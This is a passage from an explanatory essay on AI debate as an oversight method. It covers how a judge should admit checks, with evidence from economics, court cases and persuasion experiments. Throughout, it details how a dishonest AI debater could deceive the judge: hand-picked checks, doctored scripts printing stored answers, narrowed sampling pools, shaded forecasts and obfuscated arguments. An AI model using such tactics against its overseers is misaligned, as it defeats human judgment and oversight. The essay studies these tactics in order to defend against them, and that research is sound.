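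In other cases the judge should choose the check at random. In a version of the van dispute with three jobs, the programs are equally likely to agree or disagree on each, the debater claims they agree on at least two, and the judge can run one job.

- If the debater picks the job and any agreement wins, it gets away with a false claim whenever the programs agree on exactly one job. That is three of the eight possible patterns, so the judge is wrong 37.5 percent of the time.
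- If the judge ignores the debater and always runs the first job, the judge is wrong when the programs agree only on that job and when they agree only on the other two. That is 25 percent of the time.
- If the debater must first name two jobs on which the programs agree, and the judge tosses a coin to decide which of those to run, a truthful debater always passes. A debater with only one agreement has to bluff about the other job, and the judge catches it half the time. The judge is wrong about 19 percent of the time (3/8 × 1/2).

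Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better than the coin toss in this case. Suppose the programs agree on the first two jobs only. Whichever of those the judge runs, the result would be the same if the programs agreed on that job alone. The judge's chances of error must therefore add up to at least 1 across three situations: agreement on both jobs, on the first alone, and on the second alone. The same is true for each of the other two pairs of jobs, and the coin toss meets all three limits with the lowest possible total error. The coin toss works because the debater has to say more than the judge will verify, without knowing which part the judge will pick.

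A judge who has to let the debater choose the checks can still limit which choices count. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) considers five facts, each with an even chance of supporting the speaker. The listener should say yes if at least three of them do, but the speaker can show only two. If any two supporting facts are enough, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. If the facts are numbered one to five and the two shown must have consecutive numbers, the listener is wrong in 5. A speaker with just two supporting facts probably doesn't have a consecutive pair, while a speaker with three or more nearly always does. In a debate, somebody other than the debater would have to number the checks, because a debater who knew the results would put the two that supported it side by side.

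### An experiment on who picks the check

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports an experiment on a game of this kind with 540 students in Nottingham. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others. The sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand, and the receiver earned one for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Some receivers saw neither card, some chose one card to see, and some saw a card that the sender chose. The students played 30 rounds with changing partners.

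The table compares how often receivers decided correctly with the best result that theory allows if both players respond rationally to each other.

| | No card shown | Receiver picks the card | Sender picks the card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good hand is 11 or more: actual | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Good hand is 11 or more: theory | 56% | 81% | 81% |
| Good hand is 9 or more: actual | 64% | 87% | 83% |
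| Good hand is 9 or more: theory | 66% | 89% | 89% |

Seeing a card helped the receiver a great deal, but whether the sender or the receiver picked it made no significant difference. This result is consistent with theory, which also allows for worse outcomes when the sender picks. At worst, the receiver then does no better than with no card, whereas a receiver who picks the card can always gain something from it.

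The players departed from theory in several ways. When receivers saw no card and a good hand was 11 or more, they should have rejected every hand, but they accepted 44 percent. Receivers did significantly worse than the theoretical best when the sender picked the card. They came close to it when they picked for themselves, although they checked the card that the sender claimed was higher, as they should have, only 65 percent of the time. Senders who had the choice showed their higher card 96 percent of the time.

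Receivers made different mistakes depending on who picked the card, and the effects roughly cancelled out. In the sessions with a threshold of 11, receivers who picked the card caught a lie in 30 percent of the hands that senders claimed were good, compared with less than 4 percent when the sender picked. They therefore accepted fewer of the bad hands containing one high card (44 percent against 68). But they were too trusting when a low card matched the sender's claim, and accepted more of the bad hands without a high card (23 percent against 14). Burdea and colleagues suggest that choosing the card may have given receivers an illusion of control.

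The result doesn't show that a debate judge can safely let the debaters choose. These senders had only two cards to choose from, and only 27 percent of bad hands contained a 7 or higher, so even the better card often gave a bad hand away. The dishonest debater in the van dispute has 3,000 agreements and can always show one. Burdea and colleagues also warn that receivers could be hurt by giving up the choice in more complex settings. Their game had no rival sender, so it can inform debate rules only by analogy.

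### A random draw from an agreed pool

The simplest rule is that the debaters agree on a pool of possible checks and the judge draws from it at random. If the pool is the whole archive, the dishonest debater can no longer pick an unrepresentative job.

One draw can mislead in either direction, but a few draws are quite reliable. Suppose the judge runs five random jobs and accepts the claim if the programs agree on at least four. If they agree on 9,600 of the 10,000 jobs, the honest debater passes 98.5 percent of the time. If they agree on only 3,000, the dishonest debater passes 3 percent of the time. A barely false claim is harder to catch. If the programs agree on 49 percent of the jobs, the claim passes 18 percent of the time.

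The dishonest debater will therefore try to change the pool. For example, the archive might contain 2,000 jobs from a season of light loads, with the programs agreeing on 1,500 of them. The debater proposes drawing only from these 2,000 jobs, arguing that the older records are unreliable. If the judge agrees, the false claim's chance of passing rises from 3 to 63 percent, even though every draw is still random. The debater can also challenge jobs after the draw. If it may reject one drawn job as faulty and draw again, its chance of getting an agreement on that draw rises from 30 to 51 percent.

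Setting the pool by the wording of the claim is a good defence against both. If the claim is about the archive, the pool should be the archive, and anyone who wants to exclude a job must say so before the draw. Requiring both debaters to consent to the pool is also unwise unless there is a fallback, because the dishonest one could refuse every fair pool.

A random draw doesn't prevent an irrelevant surprise if the pool itself is irrelevant, such as a book of probability puzzles, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest script. It also makes the honest debater somewhat less persuasive, because only one job in ten in this archive looks hard, so a random job probably won't surprise the judge. If the claim is that the programs *always* agree, random draws are a slow way to find the single counterexample that would refute it.

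### Choice by the judge

A judge who picks the job won't pick it to help a debater, and is unlikely to pick an irrelevant one, such as a game-show puzzle for a question about vans. But a debater can steer a choice that feels free, as in the card tricks, so the rule works only if the judge picks from the full archive rather than a debater's shortlist.

A judge who is free to choose which check to run can still choose a misleading one. Suppose the programs agree on all 9,000 ordinary jobs and on none of the 1,000 that look hard. The claim that they agree on most jobs is true, but a judge who is suspicious of hard jobs will check one of those, and the claim will seem false. The honest debater knows which jobs are typical but isn't allowed to choose one. This is a good reason for the judge to pick the job at random.

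A judge can also use the coin toss from Glazer and Rubinstein's game. Suppose the debater says that the programs agree on 9,600 jobs. Before running anything, the judge asks for a list of those jobs, then checks five entries at random. An accurate list always passes. If the programs agree on only 3,000 jobs, at least 69 percent of the entries are false, and five draws would miss all the false entries only 0.3 percent of the time. If they agree on 4,900, five draws would miss all the false entries 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for ordinary random draws.

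The dishonest debater will want to write a shorter list, because it needs only 5,001 entries to claim a majority. If the programs agree on 4,900 jobs, only 101 of the 5,001 entries have to be false, and five random draws would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time.

### Choice by the opponent

An opponent who knows the subject can find a false entry much faster than a judge can. In the invented debate about Bitcoin, the second debater won because it could choose the inputs the code had to work on.

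However, the opponent may be dishonest, in which case it will choose an exception to a true claim. Letting each debater choose one job doesn't help, because the judge will see one agreement and one disagreement whether the claim is true or false, and so will learn nothing from the two hours of checking.

Requiring the debater to list at least 5,001 jobs on which the programs agree solves this problem. The opponent then chooses one entry for the judge to run. An honest opponent who has compared the programs on every job will choose a false entry if there is one, so one check is enough even if only 101 entries are false. If every entry is true, a dishonest opponent cannot find a counterexample. The method works because the list replaces a claim about most jobs with a claim about every listed job, which a single counterexample can refute.

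A dishonest opponent could still choose a job for which the check is likely to go wrong, such as one that keeps the exact program running until the debate is over. An honest debater can protect itself by leaving such jobs off its list, since it needs only 5,001 of the 9,600 available. It can also leave off any job it is unsure about, because one careless entry would lose it the debate.

The honest debater can write the list only after it knows the results of thousands of checks, which took about 10,000 hours of computing in this example. If each check is an experiment that takes a lot of resources, neither debater will have run enough of them to make a list, and the opponent's choice will again be as unreliable as the opponent.

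### Registration and a log of every run

The debater must also register a check before anyone knows the result. It writes down which job it will run, how it chose the job, what script it will use, and what each possible result would mean for the claim. The system logs every run, including those that hurt the debater's case.

This prevents a debater from preparing two conclusions and using whichever fits the result. It also prevents the debater from trying 20 jobs and showing only one, provided that all 20 runs are in the log. A debater can still present a surprising but irrelevant result, but it has to write down in advance why a game-show puzzle is relevant to vans, and the judge can consider that argument before seeing the result.

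Registration helps against a dishonest script if someone reads the script and a neutral party runs it. The US Supreme Court considered a faked test in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), a case about television commercials in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the company's shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it, and real sandpaper needed to soak for about 80 minutes. The company argued that real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television.

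The Court ruled that hiding the substitution was deceptive, even if the cream could do what the commercial claimed, because viewers thought they were seeing the proof for themselves. An advertiser may film mashed potatoes in place of ice cream, which melts under studio lights, but may not present their appearance as proof of how good the ice cream is. The equivalent rule in a debate would forbid a script from printing the exact program's answer under the fast program's name, even on a job where the two answers are the same. An honest debater would have to follow the rule too, and say so if it showed a stored result to save time.

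The weak point of registration is that it works only if nobody knows the result yet. Both debaters in the van dispute have already compared the programs on every job, so the dishonest one can register a job it knows will succeed, and the log will show one run and one success. To prevent this, the logging system would have to be the debaters' only access to the archive, and even then an AI debater might work out some results in its own reasoning. Registering a random draw is safer than registering a particular job.

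A debater can also register a meaning so vague that any result fits it, or hide the important run among thousands of others. A full log can hurt an honest debater if its early runs failed because of a bug in its script, since the opponent can present each failure as a result that the debater tried to conceal.

Scientists who disagree sometimes design a test together, which is called an adversarial collaboration. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, describe the project mentioned earlier, whose members disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists, or neither are especially unwilling to change their minds. They listed 44 ways earlier studies had measured rigid thinking and struck out any that even one member considered flawed or biased. The only measure left was how far people revise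 a belief after seeing evidence.

The team then tested its materials on about 2,000 people to find political statements balanced between left and right, and sources that both sides trusted about equally. They registered the analysis in advance, and a colleague who had not taken a side in the dispute carried it out. These precautions are also useful in a debate, especially having a neutral person run the analysis.

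But the collaborators deliberately left open what size of effect would favour each view. They couldn't find a suitable benchmark in earlier work and planned to interpret the result together. Everybody agreed that the differences among the 6,181 participants were very small, but Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of two rival views could each read them as fairly strong support for their own. A debate judge has to pick a winner, so if a check were registered without agreement on how to interpret its result, the main argument would still come after the check was run.

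The collaboration also depended on good faith. Any one member could veto a measure, and vetoes eliminated 43 of the 44. A dishonest debater with the same power could easily veto the last one too.

### Forecasts that have to differ

A judge can ask both debaters at any time to forecast the result of a check. The last rule requires them to do so, and the judge sees the check only if the forecasts differ.

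This rule handles irrelevant surprises well. Both debaters forecast the same result for the Monty Hall simulation, so the rule excludes it. The dishonest debater could get it admitted by forecasting a different result, but then the judge would see that its forecast was wrong.

The rule also excludes many unrepresentative checks. If the dishonest debater proposes a hard-looking job on which it knows the programs agree, an honest opponent who has run the job will forecast agreement too. The judge can accept this result without spending an hour on it, and the opponent can explain that the job is one of the exceptions. If the opponent has not run the job, it will probably forecast disagreement, and the rule will allow the check.

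This rule makes misdirection more dangerous. Suppose the script secretly prints the exact program's answer twice. The honest opponent knows that the programs disagree on this job and forecasts a disagreement, so the rule allows the check. The outputs match, and the judge sees the honest debater's forecast fail. The rule should therefore apply only to checks that a neutral party runs.

A debater can also adjust its forecast to block a good check, which helps it if the judge already believes its false claim. Suppose the programs agree on 3,000 jobs. The honest opponent forecasts a 30 percent chance of agreement on a random job, and the dishonest debater forecasts 51 percent, which is barely enough for its claim to be true. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.7 for an agreement and 0.7 for a disagreement. A rule that required a ratio of at least 2 for an agreement would exclude a random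 draw, the fairest check available.

The rule disadvantages an honest debater whose only problem is the judge's intuition. Both debaters may know that the fast program can handle a particular job that looks hard, and only the judge would be surprised to see it succeed. Because the debaters' forecasts match, the judge never makes the failed prediction that might have weakened the judge's mistaken belief.

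| Admission rule | Unrepresentative check | Irrelevant surprise | Misdirection | How a debater can game it | Cost to an honest debater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw from an agreed pool | Stops it if the pool is fair | Stops it only if the pool contains the disputed cases | Prevents steering of the choice, but not a dishonest script | Narrow the pool, or reject jobs after the draw | Few striking examples, and some bad luck |
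| Choice by the judge | Stops it if the choice is really free | Mostly stops it | Little help, and steering is easy | Offer a shortlist, or exploit the judge's habits | The judge may choose an untypical case |
| Choice by the opponent | Stops the debater's, but allows the opponent's | Stops it only if the opponent is honest | Some help if the opponent also inspects the script | Choose an exception, or a check that will break down | Exposed to hand-picked exceptions unless it can afford a full list |
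| Registration and a complete log | Stops it only if the result is unknown | Exposes the weak argument in advance | Prevents switched conclusions, and a neutral operator can catch scripts | Run checks privately, or register vague meanings | Early failures become ammunition |
| Forecasts that differ | Stops it if the opponent knows the result | Stops it | Can make it worse | Shade a forecast to keep out a good check | Can't use a case that surprises only the judge |

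No single rule covers all three kinds of deception, but several can work together if applied in the right order. If the judge draws a job before asking for forecasts, two debaters who know the whole archive will both forecast the actual result, and the check will be discarded. The debaters should first agree on the claim's wording and the pool of jobs, then register their forecasts for a random draw. The judge then draws the job, and a neutral party runs it. Even this would not stop a debater from giving a false explanation for a genuine result.

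### Checks that only resemble the disputed case

The van dispute is easy to check because the disputed jobs are all in an archive. In a dispute about whether a technique makes a large AI model unlearn something, the debaters might have the resources to test only a much smaller model, and would then have to argue about whether it is similar enough. American courts have the same difficulty when a lawyer wants to re-create an accident or a crime.

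Courts usually require the conditions of a demonstration to be substantially similar to those of the disputed event. In *United States v. Gaskell* (1993), a father was accused of killing his baby daughter by shaking her, and said he had been trying to revive her. To show the jury how much force the injuries required, a medical examiner violently shook a rubber doll meant for practising resuscitation. The doll's neck was stiffer than a baby's, so it took more force to make the head move the same way. The examiner also couldn't say how many shakes would have caused the injuries. The jury convicted the father of involuntary manslaughter.

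The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction, partly because of this demonstration. The court required conditions to be "so nearly the same in substantial particulars as to afford a fair comparison", though not necessarily identical. The side that offers a demonstration has to show that they are, and the Tenth Circuit put the burden on the same side in *United States v. Wanoskia*. According to a New York guide for judges, *11.09 Demonstration+Experiment*, prosecutors who wanted to show what a gun does to animal tissue would first have to show that the tissue was substantially similar to the skin in the case.

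In *Gaskell*, the defence had been able to question the examiner about the doll, and the trial judge had told the jury to weigh the demonstration against the other testimony. The appeals court held that this was not enough. The examiner's admission that the neck was "a bit stiffer" was unlikely to make jurors forget the sight of a man shaking a model of a baby, and it gave them no way to work out how much less force a real baby would have needed.

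Other courts rely more on argument. *11.03 Demonstrative Evidence*, another of the New York guides, quotes a ruling that a trial court could reasonably consider unrestricted cross-examination enough protection after a demonstration with an imperfect model. The Ninth Circuit's *2.11 Tests and Experiments*, a model jury instruction, warns that the conditions of a test may not match those of the incident and lets jurors decide how much weight to give the test. A law firm's outline, Howard Nations' *Predicates 2013 Update* (2013), suggests that some courts are stricter about experiments done outside court, where the other side cannot watch and ask questions.

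In a jury trial, the judge decides whether to admit a demonstration, and the jury, which decides the facts, never sees the ones the judge excludes. In a debate, one judge would normally do both jobs, and a person who has watched a check to decide whether it is admissible can't easily forget it. Separating the jobs takes a second person if the judge is human, but with an AI judge, one copy can simply rule on admission and a fresh copy can give the verdict.

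A dishonest debater could also avoid the similarity test for any misleading demonstration by calling it an illustration. The Michigan Courts' *6.3 Demonstrative Evidence* notes that a lawyer doesn't have to replicate the event exactly if the purpose is only to illustrate an expert's testimony.

The federal courts now have a separate rule for illustrative aids, which help a jury understand evidence but are not evidence themselves. *Rule 107* of the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in December 2024, according to *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025). A court may allow an aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness, a test that strongly favours allowing the aid (John Marshall Law School, 2024). Jurors normally can't have the aid during deliberations, and the court keeps it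 in the record where practicable.

A debate could put the honest debater's hard-looking job in the same category. Because both debaters agree on the result, the judge would be allowed to watch the job to understand how a shortcut can succeed, but not to count it as evidence about the other 9,999 jobs. But people may not be able to learn from the job without also treating it as evidence about the others.

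Kassin and Dunn (1997), in *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, asked mock jurors to decide whether a man had fallen to his death by accident or had jumped. The jurors' judgments followed the physical evidence more closely when a computer animation depicted the fall neutrally, but went against it more often when each side used an animation to show its own version of events. An illustration in a debate would therefore be safer if somebody other than the debaters prepared it.

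## What an opponent's reply can repair

Even with good admission rules, a debater can give a false explanation for a genuine result. The judge then depends on the opponent to say what is wrong with the explanation. Economists have worked out when a rival's reply should reveal the truth, and psychologists have tested whether people change their minds when someone explains how a trick worked.

### When competition brings out the truth

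*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies parties who try to influence a decision maker by presenting verifiable information. A decision maker who knows the subject and thinks strategically may not need competing parties, because they can treat a party's silence as a bad sign. Competition isn't generally enough for an unsophisticated decision maker, but it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

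A debate meets this condition, because if the two van-loading programs agree on most jobs, the debater defending that claim wants the judge to know it, and if they don't, the opponent does. However, the theory also assumes that the party who wants the truth known can prove it. The opponent can't prove that the programs agree on only 3,000 jobs, because the judge would need more than a year to verify it, so the opponent can only show the judge a few results and argue about what they mean.

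The opponent also needs access to the same checks. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two companies whose drugs each work well for 20 percent of customers. Half of the customers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. If neither company reveals how well its drug works for each customer, each sells to 25 percent of customers. If only one does, its share falls to 20 percent and its rival's rises to 40, so both stay silent, even though each would sell to 34 percent if both revealed the information. If each company could also reveal how well the other's drug works, they could end up revealing everything. Debaters don't share the companies' reason for staying silent, because one debater's loss is always the other's gain. But an opponent who can't run the programs or read the script may have nothing to reveal.

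Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that tests are free and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages, but in a debate, checks take up the judge's time. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when presenting evidence is costly, adding a second party can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two parties have opposite aims. A party that stays silent to avoid the cost knows that the decision maker will think worse of its case than the evidence warrants. If another party will also present evidence, the silent party expects that evidence to correct some of the mistake, so it has less reason to present its own.

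The effect reverses when parties are penalised for hiding evidence rather than for revealing it. Each party then reveals more than it would alone, and the decision maker always gains. This is an argument for penalising a debater if the log of runs shows that it concealed failures, and against penalising debaters for each check they show.

In an experiment with 173 people in Nottingham, Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested whether competition makes people more suspicious of silence. A sender drew a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, and the sender earned more for a higher guess. In some sessions, two senders competed, and the one the receiver preferred had a better chance of being paid. Competition raised the share of 2s that senders revealed from 25 to 41 percent, and the share of 3s from 71 to 85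 percent. But when a sender stayed silent, receivers guessed no more sceptically than they did without competition. Receivers earned more under competition only because senders revealed more numbers, which left fewer to guess. Likewise, a judge may benefit from what an opponent shows them without getting better at noticing what a debater has left out.

### Which replies should count

Suppose a debater shows the judge a job on which the programs agree, and the opponent shows one on which they disagree. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Debates and Decisions* that a judge who decides in advance which replies count can do better than one who calls this a draw.

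In a van version of their model, there are five jobs, and the claim is that the programs agree on at least three of them. Both debaters know all the results, but the judge has time to see only two. There are 32 possible patterns of agreement and disagreement. If one debater shows both results, the best possible rule still gives the wrong verdict in four patterns. If both debaters show one result at the same time, the best rule makes the equivalent of five mistakes. If one debater goes first and the other replies, the judge can get this down to three with the following rule:

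| The debater shows agreement on | The opponent wins only by showing disagreement on |
| --- | --- |
| Job 1 | Job 2 |
| Job 2 | Job 3 or 5 |
| Job 3 | Job 4 |
| Job 4 | Job 2 or 5 |
| Job 5 | Job 1 or 4 |

If the debater shows job 1 and the opponent answers with job 3, the debater wins, even though the judge has seen one result on each side. If the programs disagreed on job 2, the opponent would have shown that, so the judge learns that they agree on job 2 as well.

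People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after a rival had shown that it got worse in Bangkok. They could reply with an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When the rival's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of a separate group of 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that answering Bangkok with a distant city sounds like admitting that Manila supports the other side.

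By the same reasoning, an opponent should answer a hard-looking van job with another hard-looking one. But this reply is much weaker evidence when the job is drawn from an archive of 10,000 than from a set of five. Even when the claim is true, a dishonest opponent can search the archive for an exception that closely resembles the debater's example.

A judge who mistakes both picked jobs for random draws will then go badly wrong. If the judge starts by giving the claim a 20 percent chance of being true, the agreement multiplies the odds by 3.2 and the disagreement by 4/70, which leaves the judge at about 4 percent. The judge should have stayed at 20 percent, so a hand-picked reply can at most cancel a hand-picked demonstration.

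Glazer and Rubinstein mention a format that makes no mistakes in the five-job case. The debater lists three jobs, and the opponent wins by showing a disagreement on any of them. The list of 5,001 jobs described earlier is a larger version of this.

The order of speaking also matters. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that consulting people with opposed interests publicly and in sequence is the only minimal arrangement that is both efficient and robust to collusion. This is a reason to forbid demonstrations in a debate's last turn, when the opponent can no longer answer.

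### Attacking what a demonstration implies

A dishonest debater who shows a hand-picked example may mislead without saying anything false. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, from their debates between people. The honest debater had to pick one of its opponent's claims to dispute, so when every claim was correct, it couldn't dispute the misleading impression they gave together. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can then accept each statement and argue about that question.

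A debate with checks could also require the debater to state the missing step as a separate claim, so that the opponent has a specific false sentence to attack. For a hand-picked job, the claim would be "this check is typical". For the Monty Hall simulation, it would be "this result is relevant to the question". For a doctored script or a stored answer, it would be "the fast program computed this by the method I described".

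Barnes and Christiano also let the opponent cross-examine. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. If a debater has prepared a conclusion for each result of the check, the opponent could ask a copy saved before the check ran what a disagreement between the programs would mean. If the copy answers that a disagreement would only be one of the inevitable exceptions, the judge can see that the debater was going to claim victory either way.

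None of this helps an opponent who knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes raised this problem in 2020, and she and Christiano call such arguments *obfuscated*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so one of the statements must be false, but it can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could use the answers to factor the number, and Barnes and Christiano assume that neither debater can do that.

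Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to recognise this trick, but they believe that a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater keeps adding claims that would probably be true if its answer were right and have about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After ten such claims, an argument for a wrong answer almost certainly contains a false one, but even the debater who built it doesn't know which. Honest arguments can look much the same. In an honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped, the largest disagreement about any final step was between probabilities of roughly 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

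A dishonest debater could hide a false explanation of a check in the same way. Suppose it gives a 100-step mathematical explanation of why the shortcut works on jobs with many small parcels, and one step is wrong. If the opponent can't find that step and asks the judge to examine five at random, there is a 5 percent chance that the judge will examine the wrong step.

The protocol that Li and colleagues propose would reject this explanation because it is too sensitive to a single error. They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which they can calculate for any way of combining sub-claims. If the conclusion is false, an opponent who samples sub-claims as the protocol prescribes will pick a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which one is false. For the majority of papers described at the beginning, ρ was 4. For a chain of steps that must all be true, ρ is the number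 of steps, so the 100-step explanation has a ρ of 100. If the protocol's limit on ρ is lower than that, the opponent wins by pointing this out.

A single demonstration does much better by this measure. Its conclusion depends on three claims: that the check is typical, that it is relevant, and that the debater has given its true cause. ρ is therefore 3, and the judge can examine all three. Checking takes more work when each claim rests on further claims. With a ρ of 4 at each of three levels, one run of the debate may have only a 1 in 64 chance (1/4³) of reaching a false claim at the bottom, and the judge would need about 190 runs to be 95 percent sure of reaching one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can use human judgment only by asking questions can do substantially better on such an argument.

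*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that puts the burden on the debater who makes the argument. The opponent only has to give a probability for each sub-claim. The debater must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction, and defend that answer. If neither side can find a flaw, the opponent wins. In the van dispute, the opponent might give only a 2 percent chance that another hard-looking job would turn out the same way, and the debater would have to show that this is too low. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments if small changes in the probabilities would overturn them.

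### Whether people listen

These results are about what an opponent can prove, but a human judge may keep believing a demonstration even after hearing a good reply. The closest evidence comes from experiments with fake psychics, like those described earlier, in which telling people that the performer was a magician made little difference. *Experiencing misinformation* (Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explaining the trick helps.

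The first experiment took place at open days for prospective students at Goldsmiths, University of London. The experimenter introduced the performer as someone who had done better than chance in laboratory tests. The performer then guessed colours and staged a séance, much as in the 2018 shows.

Before the show, 225 students filled in a questionnaire about psychic powers and then read one of three versions of the next page. One group got no warning. Another read that the performer was a professional magician and not a real psychic. The third group also read that he would do his tricks with a helper in the audience, an electronic die, and vague statements that fit almost anyone.

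Without a warning, belief in psychic powers rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. With the general warning, it still rose by nearly 0.2 points, a borderline result (p = 0.054). Among students who had read about the method, belief changed by less than 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. These students were also less inclined than the unwarned group to say the performer had used psychic powers. The evidence that the specific warning worked better than the general one is weaker, because the uncertainty ranges for the two changes in belief overlap.

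The two warnings made students equally ready to agree that they had seen trickery. But many in the general-warning group seem to have accepted both the trick and the psychic explanation. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that "it's a trick" didn't explain the details of what the students saw, so students took the unexplained details as evidence of psychic powers. An opponent who says only that the debater is cheating may likewise leave the judge with unexplained details that seem to support the debater's claim.

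A reply in a debate comes after the demonstration, and the second experiment tested that order. The show was watched by 125 psychology students, about half of whom had read the specific warning. They rated their belief in psychic powers, heard how the performer had done it, then rated their belief again. It fell sharply, by about the same amount with or without the warning, and was still lower a week later.

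Kuhn and colleagues didn't measure belief before the second show, so we can't tell whether the explanation only undid the show's effect or took belief below where it started. Only 78 of the students answered a week later, and those who had stopped believing might have been more willing to come back. Every student heard the explanation, so the study can't show how much ratings would have fallen without it. The students also knew beforehand that the experiment was about magic and deception. Nobody disputed the explanation, but in a debate the dishonest debater would try to rebut it.

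Research on science denial also supports replying. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments on messages that, for example, discourage vaccination. Participants, 1,773 in total according to Nieman Lab, were presented with an interview with a science denier, followed by a content rebuttal (the facts about the topic), a technique rebuttal (an explanation of the method the denier uses to mislead), or both. Leaving the denier unanswered made people's attitudes and intentions towards vaccination and similar behaviour more negative. According to Scientific American, both kinds of rebuttal reduced the denier's influence, especially among people already vulnerable to such beliefs. Combining them was apparently no better than using one.

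In the van dispute, a content rebuttal would be that the programs agree on only 3,000 jobs, and a technique rebuttal would be that the debater searched for a job on which they agree. The technique rebuttal takes less effort to follow because the judge doesn't have to learn anything about vans. But a dishonest opponent can accuse an honest debater of cherry-picking just as easily. The participants in these experiments heard the accusation only from the side that was right, so the results don't show whether people can tell a fair accusation from an unfair one. A judge should therefore ask the accuser for evidence that the debater used the trick.

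### What a good reply contains

Against an **unrepresentative check**, the opponent should say what the judge hasn't seen and then let the judge sample it. Suppose, as before, that the programs agree on only 20 of the 1,000 hard-looking jobs, and the debater showed one of those 20. The opponent says so and asks the judge to draw three more hard-looking jobs at random. The programs will disagree on all three about 94 percent of the time. If the programs agreed on 9,600 of the 10,000 jobs, as the debater claims, they would disagree on only 400, so even if all 400 were hard-looking, three disagreements in a row would happen only about 6 percent of the time. If the demonstration had wrongly raised the judge's confidence in the debater's claim from 20 to 44 percent, seeing three disagreements would lower it to about 5 percent.

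If the judge finds probabilities hard to follow, the opponent can use the same trick to support the opposite conclusion. It picks a job on which the programs disagree and presents an equally impressive demonstration, while openly saying that this proves nothing either. The judge can then see that the method would work for any claim. A dishonest opponent can also use this reply against an honest debater who hand-picked a job, but not against one who drew a job at random. If the programs agree on 9,600 of 10,000 jobs, an opponent who must also draw at random will get a disagreement only 4 percent of the time.

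The opponent can answer an **irrelevant surprise** in one sentence, without computing anything. The opponent accepts that swapping doors wins two thirds of the time, and adds that this would be true even if the fast program failed on every job in the archive. Accepting the result is important because a long argument about game shows would keep the judge's attention on the wrong subject. If the debater says that the simulation was a test of the judge's intuition, the opponent can point out that people with good intuition fail it too.

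To counter **misdirection**, the opponent has to identify the actual cause of the misleading result, preferably with a check that would come out differently if the opponent were wrong. If the script printed the exact program's answer twice, the opponent names the line responsible and asks the judge to run the fast program by itself, which takes a second. The judge can see that the answer is different without understanding the script. If the debater steered the judge to one job out of four, the opponent shows that the programs disagree on the other three.

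### When the honest side has no good reply

The opponent may not know how a misleading demonstration was produced. Its records show that the fast program can't do a certain job, yet the judge has just watched the program succeed. A neutral party can rerun the job on a clean machine, and if the program fails there, the judge can ignore the demonstration without learning how it worked. But if the answer is stored inside the program, the rerun will succeed too. The opponent can then say only that something must be wrong. That is no more specific than the general warning in the psychic experiment, and a dishonest opponent would say the same about a surprising result that was genuine.

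The judge could follow Brown-Cohen and colleagues and refuse to rely on any explanation that its proposer can't defend against a new test. An honest debater would sometimes lose a point this way, because it may have a true result that it can't explain.

The opponent may also run out of time for checks. If the judge has four hours and the dishonest debater uses three of them on hand-picked jobs, the opponent gets one random draw from the archive. When the claim is false, that draw is an agreement 30 percent of the time, and the opponent's reply then supports the false claim. With three draws, the chance that all are agreements is under 3 percent, and a single disagreement leaves the judge less confident in the claim than before the draws. The simplest protection is to reserve at least half of the judge's time for replies.

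Finally, the judge may be unable to follow the reply. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can often be justifiably 90 percent sure of something without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson doesn't have, or on a feel for the subject from seeing many examples. An opponent that has seen thousands of loading programs might recognise at once that a success doesn't look like the result of a shortcut. Unless the opponent can turn that impression into a check, the judge can only weigh its word against what they saw themselves.

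## Measuring whether the honest debater wins

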